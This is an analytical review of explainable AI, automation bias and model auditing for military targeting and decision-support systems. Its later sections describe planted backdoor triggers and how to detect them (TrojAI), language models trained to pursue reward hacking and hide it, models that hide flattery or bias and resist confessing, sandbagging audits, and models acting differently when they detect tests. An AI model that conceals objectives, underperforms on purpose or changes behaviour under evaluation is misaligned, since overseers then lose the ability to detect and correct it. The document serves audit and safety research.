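Hamid and colleagues noticed this because they measured how wrong each prediction was, by subtracting the agent's rating of the predicted move from its rating of the move it made. If the agent rated its move at 60, predicting a move rated 58 would be an error of 2, and predicting one rated −10 would be an error of 70. Scoring predictions as right or wrong showed a difference between the two displays in only one of the 17 predictions, but the finer measure showed differences in six. In three of those six, the outdated list had misled people.

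### Explanations that nobody tests, and rules that people misread

Many researchers claim that a method makes AI understandable without testing it on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched the titles and abstracts in a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers checked these 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7 per cent of all the explainable AI papers.

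The true figure is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", which researchers often use to describe such tests. Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent, but they cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. On either estimate, most papers offer no evidence that their explanations help people.

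Some of the existing tests are weak. Suh and colleagues found that many papers asked participants little more than whether they thought an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously defective one. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Students often stood in for pilots, doctors and other intended users.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory shows why even fully transparent explanations need testing. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) studied formal specifications, which are precise rules that an autonomous system's plan must obey. One rule might require a robot to stay away from its opponents throughout a game, and another to reach a flag within 20 seconds. Researchers often call such rules interpretable because each symbol has an exact meaning.

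The 62 participants had to decide whether a set of rules guaranteed that the blue team would win a game of capture the flag. They could answer that it did, that no plan could satisfy the rules, or that a plan could satisfy them and still let blue lose. On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Half of the sets of rules guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have been right about 50 per cent of the time.

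Participants tended to approve the rules they saw, so they did well when the rules were valid and badly when the rules allowed a loss. To reject a set of rules, a person has to think of a plan that obeys all of them and still fails, which is harder than confirming that each rule looks sensible. Translating the rules into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

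Siu and colleagues did not test operators watching a live system, and they classed only 13 of the 62 participants as familiar with formal methods. The experiment still casts doubt on whether a readable model is enough. A person may understand every branch of a decision tree and still miss the combination of conditions that leads it to attack a civilian vehicle.

### How people respond to an AI's advice

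Research on overreliance in military tasks has mostly tested advice without explanations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer.

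In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them aware of its limits. The fall is less certain than the rise because few people scored highly on knowledge and experience. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the AI's advice was sometimes right.

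In May 2025, three years after that survey, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 of them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

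The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser, changing their answers almost twice as often when it had reportedly undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training. The civilians in this comparison made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also identified more aircraft correctly in practice (77 per cent against the civilians' 52 per cent), although the difference in following wrong advice remained when the analysis allowed for this. The cadets had volunteered for the study and took part after AI tools had become much more familiar.

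Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that training had not reduced algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful. They say they counted only cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, and that following the advice meant switching. But their total of 516 trials for the cadets is close to the number expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). If they did, a cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

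Neither experiment shows whether a heatmap would have made people more or less willing to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the advice independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In the FCAS demonstrator, the button that requests further investigation may therefore protect civilians better than the heatmap, if operators have time to use it.

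### Wood's case for training over explanation

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations have limited value for people who use AI in combat. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain little or no AI and don't need them. If nobody supervises a weapon during its mission, nobody can read an explanation in time to act on it. For opaque systems that people do supervise, his argument runs as follows:

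1. Responsible use requires a person who can reliably predict what the system will do in a given situation.
2. Training and long experience with a particular system give people that ability better than explanations do.
3. Explanations may create undue confidence and make such training seem less necessary.
4. Explanations are therefore valuable mainly to the people who design systems and find their faults.

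To meet Wood's requirement for prediction, the operator of a drone exploring a tunnel need only know how it would respond to a given obstacle. Nobody can know what the drone will find there, or therefore exactly what it will do. Predicting responses seems necessary for responsible use, but it isn't sufficient. An operator might correctly predict that a recogniser will label every van with a mast as a military radar. That knowledge would protect a television crew only if the operator could tell a television van from a military radar or kept the system away from places where television crews work.

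Wood supports his preference for training with an analogy to combat dogs. A handler cannot read a dog's mind, but learns from long experience when it will behave well and when it may not. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including searching for food and looking for something to roll in. He could describe the signs to a stranger, but a stranger who had never seen Buddy sniff normally would not know what counts as "faster" sniffing.

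The analogy shows a real weakness of explanations, since an operator who has never seen a recogniser's normal heatmaps cannot tell when one is abnormal. But an operator might learn to interpret heatmaps, just as Buddy's owner has learned to interpret his sniffing. In the Oregon State review, people found more faults when explanations were combined with a training procedure than with explanations alone. Wood himself allows that explanations might supplement good teamwork between people and machines.

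A dog also changes slowly, while a software update can change a recogniser overnight. If armed forces replace models within weeks of a new release, as the Pentagon intends, handlers will have little time to get to know any of them. The game experiments don't directly support learning by familiarity either, since people did not get better at predicting the tank agent over 14 choices. But they made those choices in a single session, and Wood has months or years of joint training in mind. The West Point results fit his view that training matters, but Kahn and colleagues did not compare training with explanations.

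Wood also cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. He blames poor teamwork between the crew and the ship's Aegis combat system, including overconfidence in the system, and argues that explaining its processing would not have addressed the cause. Kahn and colleagues instead describe too little trust in the system, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected this. Both accounts suggest that the crew and the system worked badly together, but they differ too much for the case to establish that training is a better remedy than explanation.

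The evidence that explanations create undue confidence is stronger. In the game study by Hamid and colleagues, people relied on a popular explanation when it no longer applied, and in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people confidently approved faulty rules. Wood gives an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image recogniser's heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog. An operator who saw only the heatmap for the wrong label might well accept that label. DARPA, however, found that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, so their effect probably depends on the explanation and on whether the user has time to question it.

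Wood fears that armed forces will treat explanations as a "check box" and deploy systems without properly trained handlers. None of these experiments tests that prediction about institutions, and a training certificate could become a formality just as easily.

His conclusion that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters is too narrow in one respect. The people who found the game agent's flaws had experience of strategy games but no background in AI. Officers who know air defence could do similar work before a recogniser enters service. Designers may also need more than an explanation, since people in the X-ray and dog-photograph experiments often missed shortcuts that nobody had told them about. On this evidence, when people use an explanation seems to matter more than their profession. Explanations are more useful before and after a mission, when people can test them, than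 during it.

### Failures that training never showed

Wood's preference for training is hardest to defend when failures are rare. He accepts that training cannot cover every situation, and that a system may behave in new ways when it encounters something unfamiliar. Suppose a recogniser makes a certain mistake once in every 1,000 detections. An operator who has trained on 500 detections has about a 61 per cent chance of never having seen it (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If the mistake happens only when snow covers a vehicle's roof, an operator who trains only in summer will not see it, however long the training lasts.

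Long experience could even make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 500 correct detections has good reason to trust the next one. The recogniser may give no warning that a scene is unfamiliar, as a dog might by behaving nervously, and may score the snow-covered truck as high as any launcher.

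A heatmap might provide the missing warning, for example by highlighting the snow instead of the vehicle. DARPA's finding about unusual cases supports this idea, but Turek's slides do not describe the cases. The outdated list of moves failed when the game changed, though an explanation of the agent's current choice would not have had that fault. A heatmap could also highlight the snow-covered truck while the recogniser mistook its shape for a launcher's, leaving the operator with both a high score and a reassuring picture.

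Neither training nor explanations can therefore be the only protection against failures that nobody has seen. Testers can look for some of these failures in advance by changing the weather, background and vehicles in an image, then give operators specific limits, such as "do not rely on detections in snow". For untested conditions, it is safer to tell operators to get evidence from another source before confirming a target. Operators can follow either rule without understanding the recogniser, but they have to notice that conditions have changed.

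### What a trial of the FCAS display would need

Researchers could use the FCAS demonstrator to test whether its heatmaps improve decisions. They would randomly assign trained operators to work with no heatmap, the real LIME heatmap, or a fake one that only highlights the edges of the detected object. If operators liked the fake heatmap as much as the real one and confirmed as many targets with it, the real one would be reassuring them without giving them useful information.

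The researchers would plant mistakes in the detections, including some under conditions the operators had never met in training. They would record separately how often operators confirmed correct and incorrect detections, how long they took, and how often they asked for further investigation. Before some detections, they would also ask operators to predict what the recogniser would do. A questionnaire could measure how much operators liked the display, but a high score would not count as evidence of better decisions.

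Such a trial would need about 200 incorrect detections in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent in the share that operators wrongly confirmed. It would need more if each operator judged several, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. If the recogniser were wrong only once in 100 detections, as a good one might be, each group would need 20,000 detections to include 200 mistakes. The researchers could shorten the trial by making mistakes more frequent, but this would make operators more cautious, and the result would then understate how much they would rely on a recogniser that was almost always right.

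## What a model audit can and cannot establish

Rare mistakes make it hard to audit a recogniser as well as to study how operators use it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific criteria. They found no widely adopted norms for audits as of January 2024, so a supplier who advertised an "independent audit" could have meant a week of queries or a full review of the training data.

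Suppose a contract requires a target recogniser to mislabel at most 1 per cent of civilian trucks as missile launchers, and not to rely on the background. A test runs the recogniser on labelled images and counts its mistakes. A red team acts as the enemy and tries to cause mistakes, for instance by parking a truck under a camouflage net. If the team causes ten, the army knows that such mistakes can happen but not how common they are in ordinary use, because the team went looking for them. Certification is an authority's decision that the recogniser meets a standard. Auditors can use tests and red-team attacks and advise the certifying authority, but they also have to check whether the test images matched the contract and whether the supplier delivered the version it tested.

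### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues classify audits by what the auditor can see and do.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible use on a target recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor chooses | Run test images, replace backgrounds, try attacks by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or the activity of certain neurons | Guide an attack by small changes in the probabilities |
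| White-box | All weights, activity and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Compute gradient heatmaps, search for planted triggers, look for unusual weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Check whether all the launcher photographs came from one site |

Outside-the-box access does not let auditors run the model, so they also need one of the other kinds of access. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any calculation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

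One objection to black-box audits is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For grey-scale images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible inputs has more than 120,000 digits. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows which ones will be tested can correct the model's answers to those without fixing the underlying fault.

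Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. Suppose a supplier adds a filter that deletes every launcher label at known hospitals. An auditor who sees only the final output will find no mistakes there, even if the recogniser labels every ambulance a launcher. The mistakes will appear when the army encounters a field hospital that the filter doesn't cover.

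An auditor with white-box access can calculate the slope of the score for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, and use those slopes to work out how to change the image to cause a mistake. An auditor with only black-box access could estimate the same slopes by changing one pixel at a time, but this would take about 50,000 queries for each step of the attack. Faster black-box methods exist, though Casper and colleagues regard many of them as inefficient versions of white-box attacks. An auditor with the weights can also alter the activity inside the network directly, which may expose failures that are hard to find by altering the image.

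Internal access may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues consider a language model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect examples of it adapting its answers or not. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't have that information. The same test could show whether a decision-support system registers which route a commander prefers. But a simple classifier may fail even when the information is present, if the model encodes it in a complicated way.

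*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide concrete evidence about the particular system and work on any type of model. The paper also claims that their results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This claim is too strong, because an output shows what the system does with one input under test conditions, and practice may differ from the test. Casper and colleagues do not propose abandoning queries, so the two papers differ mainly in emphasis.

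### How much a clean test proves

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. With the right assumptions, a test can at least limit how often the system fails. Let p be the probability that the recogniser labels a civilian truck as a launcher. The probability that it makes no such mistake in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

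(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the recogniser labels 300 civilian trucks without calling any of them a launcher, the upper bound is 1 per cent, which just meets the contract requirement. A single mistake in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 trials, and the test no longer shows that the recogniser meets the requirement. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

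Even a low bound on the error rate can permit many mistakes. A recogniser that examines 5,000 trucks a day and mislabels 1 per cent of them as launchers produces 50 false detections a day.

The 95 per cent is the probability that the test catches a recogniser that mislabels exactly 1 per cent of trucks, not the probability that this recogniser is good enough. If 20 suppliers each submitted a recogniser with that error rate, about one would get through 300 trials without a mistake by luck. A single supplier could get the same result by repeating the test on fresh images and reporting only the clean run. The auditors therefore need to know about every run, including those the supplier abandoned.

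The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. If the 300 images show ten trucks, photographed 30 times each, and the recogniser's mistakes depend on the model of truck, the test is closer to ten trials than 300. For ten error-free trials, the upper bound on the error rate is about 26 per cent.

The bound also assumes that the trials come from the same conditions as the recogniser's use, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. Suppose the recogniser passes 3,000 trials in summer, which gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate. In service, 5 per cent of the trucks it sees have snow on them, and it mislabels half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2.5 per cent, or 25 times the bound. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applies only to trucks in summer.

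If a share q of the cases in service falls outside the tested conditions, the recogniser could in principle fail on all of them. The upper bound on its overall failure rate then becomes

(1 − q) × 3/n + q

With q at 5 per cent, the 3,000 summer trials give a bound of about 5.1 per cent. Ten times as many summer trials would lower it only to 5.01 per cent. Adding 300 clean trials in snow to the original 3,000 would lower it to about 0.15 per cent, although the guaranteed confidence would fall to about 90 per cent because the summer and snow bounds would both have to hold. A few hundred trials in neglected conditions can therefore lower the bound more than thousands in familiar ones. The auditors still have to know which conditions they have neglected and how common these will be. In war, the enemy can make them more common, for example by painting trucks white.

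Simulated images make it practical to run 30,000 trials, but the bound then applies only to simulated trucks. To extend it to real trucks, the auditors would need separate evidence that the recogniser makes the same mistakes on real and simulated images.

### Searching for planted triggers

An enemy who plants a trigger in a recogniser deliberately exploits the same gap. Suppose the recogniser ignores any launcher with a small yellow polygon on its roof. No test image contains the polygon, so the recogniser passes every trial, and the bound does not cover launchers that carry it. Auditors have to search for the trigger inside the model, or for inputs that resemble it.

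In September 2020, people using a tool from Carnegie Mellon University outperformed automated detectors. The tool altered images until the classifier changed its label, and the altered images gave a rough picture of the trigger. The user then picked out a suspicious colour or cropped a suspicious patch and tested it as a possible trigger. According to Turek, the exact trigger wasn't necessary to set off the backdoor. That makes the auditor's search easier, but it also allows people other than the original attacker to exploit a poisoned model. Turek recommends that automated systems do the first sorting and people make the final decision.

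The final decision needs care, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an army receives 1,000 models, 10 of which have been poisoned with a trigger. A detector catches 90 per cent of the poisoned models but also flags 10 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 9 poisoned models and 99 clean ones, so only about one warning in 12 is correct. Of the 892 models it passes, one is poisoned. A clean scan therefore reduces the probability that a model is poisoned from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

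The tool was part of a collaboration with TrojAI, a programme on planted triggers. The programme began in 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Government evaluators trained clean and poisoned models, and research teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection, and most forms of both require white-box access.

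Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set of similar models known to be clean or poisoned. In large models, the trace a trigger leaves in the weights becomes too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. A typical version for images puts a patch on many pictures and uses the gradient to adjust the patch until the model gives them all the same wrong label. If a small patch does this reliably, somebody may have planted it as a trigger. The method needs far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

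In one experiment, the evaluators used this kind of search on networks that recognise traffic signs. They examined the patches that changed the label more than 80 per cent of the time on poisoned models. When the attack began from a type of sign with a planted trigger, 73 per cent of these patches produced the trigger's wrong label, and most of those looked like the trigger.

The search also found working patches in clean models, although they were less reliable than planted triggers, which nearly always worked. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities. In their example, a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs has learned to associate sports fields with schools. It may label a military base with a football pitch as a school, and an enemy who knew this could build a pitch to hide a base.

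This is the same kind of spurious correlation as the grass behind the tanks. An enemy could exploit the weakness whether or not somebody planted it, so its origin may matter little to an army deciding whether to use the model. An inquiry into sabotage would need to know whether it was planted, and the patch alone may not be enough to establish that.

Auditors may also need to recognise the trigger that the search has reconstructed. It is often an abstract pattern, so one TrojAI team used an image generator to turn it into a more natural picture. The team came second in a 2024 competition in which 100 survey participants saw pictures reconstructed from a network with 16 planted triggers and chose the trigger from a list of eight. For this team's pictures, 92 per cent correctly chose a clownfish and 85 per cent a fork, but only 5 per cent recognised a texture of elephant skin and 3 per cent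 an apple, both below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. An auditor would have to identify the trigger without a list.

Detectors that performed well in one round of TrojAI often did not perform well in another. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to the models they were trained on, and that a technique developed for images needed substantial work to be useful for text. In one round with language models, the four best detectors separated clean and poisoned models perfectly. When the evaluators then tested the detectors on models whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time, performance varied widely and was close to guessing in the worst case.

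That comparison used only 12 models. In an earlier round with models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers hardly affected the detectors. But a weak trigger can still be useful to an attacker who has many chances to use it. If a launcher disappears from the recogniser's output in four frames out of ten, that may be enough to delay an attack on it.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The number of possible texts is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. TrojAI did not cover models with more than seven billion weights, models trained to reason at length, or agents. Its results therefore do not extend to the current models that armed forces are adopting for decision support.

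Engineers may not be able to remove a trigger that an audit finds. Further training and pruning (deleting some of the weights) can make the trigger less effective, but Reese and colleagues report that no method guarantees complete removal without damaging normal performance. Replacing a recogniser that contains a trigger may be safer than repairing it.

### Hidden objectives in language models

A language model can have a fault that doesn't depend on a trigger, such as a slight political bias in all its advice. The auditor then has to identify the model's goal or consistent bias, and can't rely on the model's own description of it.

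Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model) and then to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the objective without being told what it was. This shows that people can find an objective a model has been trained to conceal, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often they would succeed.

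Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger set of 56 models, all based on Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one more effective than the other. Each combination of behaviour, teaching method and confession training produced one model.

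The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could hold ordinary conversations with the model under investigation. In most runs it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a third language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each audit 16 times. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Tool, in addition to conversation | Type of access | Success (%) |
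|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5 |
| Continue a raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0 |
| Write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2 |
| Continue from a forced opening, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6 |
| Adjust internal activity to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3 |

The most effective tools put the model in situations where its training not to confess had less effect. A model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it when writing the user's side of the conversation. For example, some models had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When they wrote the user's message, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the auditor to compare the models' responses to people from different companies.

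The benefit of interpretability tools, which examine or alter a model's internal activity, depended on how the models had been trained. Among models with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 per cent with conversation alone to 46.9 per cent for those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations. For models with the stronger training against confession, the success rate fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points when the tools were used.

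One tool could still be very useful for detecting a particular behaviour. For one type of model that was biased against AI regulation, conversation alone revealed the bias in only 1 of 16 audits. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into features that people can often name, raised the number to 8 of 16. The auditor saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, and so asked about those subjects. However, the tool that forced the model's opening words succeeded in 15 of 16 audits without any access to the model's internals.

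Part of the problem was that the auditor sometimes had relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. The tool meant to make models more honest also led some models to report faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may use the same tools better.

These results do not support Casper and colleagues' expectation that white-box access would allow much closer scrutiny, at least for this task and this auditor. They also don't show that access through a product's chat window is enough, because the three best tools require the auditor to control the raw text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A finished product may not allow this, so an army that wanted such an audit would have to specify this access in the contract.

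The success rates overstate how reliable a verdict would be. The auditor had ten guesses, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would flag a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. False alarms were a serious problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where auditors looked for models that concealed their abilities in tests. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five when they could also train the models.

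Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), an OpenAI study of November 2026 found that six models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in a safety test than in comparable real use. The comparison is approximate because the researchers could only roughly match the test to real cases. The 3/n calculation assumes that the model fails as often in use as in the test, so a difference in either direction would undermine it.

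### Claims about presence, frequency and absence

The firmest conclusion an audit can reach is that a fault exists. If the recogniser labels an ambulance in an image as a launcher, and someone else gets the same result with the same version and image, that is enough to establish the fault. The auditors need no statistics or access to the weights. If replacing the background changes the label, they can also conclude that the recogniser relies on the background for that image, whatever its heatmaps highlight.

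Auditors need more evidence to establish intent than to establish a fault. If a patch hides launchers from the model, the model has a fault even if nobody planted it. To show sabotage, the auditors would have to find evidence of the act, such as altered training images or a record of somebody changing the weights.

To claim that a fault is rare, the auditors need a random sample of the conditions in which the army will use the recogniser. They also have to name those conditions and the version they tested. If a red team fails to cause a mistake in 300 attempts, the auditors cannot conclude that the recogniser will fail at most 1 per cent of the time in service, because the attempts were not a random sample of those conditions. They also cannot conclude that a more skilful attacker would fail 99 per cent of the time.

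Auditors can establish that a fault is absent if a model is simple enough to analyse completely. The invented aircraft classifier labels an aircraft "hostile" when 0.01 × (speed − 400) + 2N − 0.1A is above zero. If the system receives a transponder signal, N is 0. At 400 knots or less, the first term cannot be positive, and at any altitude above sea level the last term lowers the score. Auditors can therefore be certain, without running any trials, that the classifier never labels an aircraft "hostile" under these conditions. The proof covers only the classifier's rule, and the receiver could still fail to detect a transponder signal.

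Auditors can also prove that a neural network lacks a particular behaviour if they define the behaviour narrowly enough. For example, they can add a particular patch to the top left corner of each of 5,000 stored images, run the recogniser on them, and check that the patch changes none of the labels. Casper and colleagues hope that understanding a network's internal calculations in detail will eventually support much broader assurances. So far, researchers have managed this kind of analysis only for simple tasks, and extending it to large models remains an open problem.

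For now, auditors of a large recogniser can report that a named method found no triggers in it, and that the same method found, say, nine out of ten triggers planted in similar models. They cannot conclude that the recogniser contains no trigger, and they have to repeat the search whenever the supplier retrains it.

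## Auditing under military conditions

Auditors in published research usually know which version of a model they have and can test it on data available to other researchers. Armed forces often lack both advantages. They have few images from real combat and keep many of them secret. Some suppliers withhold model weights, and new models arrive faster than a small staff can examine them.

### Few combat images and an enemy who adapts

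To test a recogniser for a war, auditors need images of the enemy's equipment in the places where the war will happen, but they have very few before it starts. Researchers use substitutes such as MSTAR, which is three decades old, and ATRNet-STAR, which contains only civilian vehicles.

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how American federal agencies buy AI, GAO writes that a test set should be large enough to give statistically useful results and represent the dataset as a whole. If the whole dataset came from one summer exercise, test images from that exercise could meet both conditions, but they would give auditors a good measurement of the recogniser's performance only in summer exercises.

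An enemy can make that measurement obsolete without knowing anything about the recogniser. In an invented example, an enemy force has 2,000 armoured vehicles, 100 of which happen to carry netting that blurs their outline. The recogniser finds 90 per cent of the vehicles without netting and 40 per cent of those with it, and the army using it destroys every vehicle it finds.

| Search | Vehicles without netting | Vehicles with netting | Vehicles found | Share found (%) |
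|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,900 | 100 | 1,750 | 87.5 |
| Second | 190 | 60 | 195 | 78.0 |
| Third | 19 | 36 | about 32 | 57 |

The recogniser is the same in all three searches, but the surviving vehicles are increasingly the ones it tends to miss. If enemy crews notice which of their vehicles survive and put netting on the rest, the share it finds will fall faster.

In the second search, 24 per cent of the vehicles carry netting (60 of 250), but only 12 per cent of those the recogniser finds do (24 of 195). An auditor who checks only the detections will therefore think netting is half as common as it is. To measure what the recogniser misses, the army has to use other means to search a random sample of the places where the recogniser reported nothing.

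An enemy may not have to change a system's input much to alter its output. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that relatively small changes to the input can substantially change the outputs of statistical AI systems, Military Times reports. He wanted policymakers to ask not only how autonomous a system is but also what happens when it fails in a particular operational environment.

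### Secret data and secret results

An auditor of a military model needs clearance to see the data, a secure computer to run the model on, and software that works on that computer. That software may not be available. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This blog post is unsigned, but its main figures agree with other accounts of GAO's findings. Staff without these tools could examine an unclassified version of a model, but not the version that works with real intelligence.

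Secrecy also obscures how many systems there are to audit. Most federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI, but the Pentagon does not. For its review of purchases, GAO chose the defence cases from a classified list of over 200 AI activities. The Pentagon later counted 378 uses, but officials told GAO that this figure is probably too low, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Even a reviewer with full clearance could estimate what share of military AI had passed an audit only for the systems on the list.

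Armed forces have a good reason to keep audit results secret. A report that a recogniser misses launchers in snow would help engineers fix it, but an enemy who read it would know when to move launchers. The same secrecy also protects suppliers and programme offices from results that are merely embarrassing. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than the government.

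Some facts about an audit would be of little use to an enemy, such as who carried it out, how many trials they ran and whether anyone acted on the findings. An armed force could publish those facts and keep the weaknesses secret. The Pentagon has been reluctant to disclose even that much. DefenseScoop asked its AI office whether and how it had vetted four frontier models, the most capable general-purpose kind, before awarding large contracts for them. The office did not give a full answer.

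### Suppliers who keep the weights

GAO found that agencies buy AI both as a product, such as a program they install, and as a service, in which the supplier provides outputs continuously. Under a service contract the supplier can keep the weights, which leaves the customer with black-box access unless the contract grants more. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force, in a response to GAO, complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics.

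An army should settle audit access before it signs the contract. If it buys a recogniser for three years and only then asks for the training images, to check whether all the launcher images came from one site, the supplier can refuse or name a price. The army cannot easily switch suppliers by then, because its operators have already trained on this recogniser.

GAO found cases in which companies introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. An audit compares a model with stated requirements, so an agency that buys this way has to write them after it has seen the product, and it may be tempted to describe whatever the product already does.

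GAO studied 13 purchases in depth, four of them by the Defense Department, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. The agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, including on contract terms for data rights and testing. An office that discovers too late that it has no right to inspect a model therefore has no regular way to warn other offices. The Defense Department and the three other agencies agreed to require officials to collect such lessons.

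### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on military use. The January 2026 strategy rejects such limits for any lawful purpose. The department dropped the company's products and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and on 13 October 2026 it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny.

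A customer who wants to audit a model needs separate contract clauses granting access to its training data, weights or original chain of thought, because the right to run the model on any lawful task does not include that access. A supplier might be less willing to grant it to a customer it expects to face in court.

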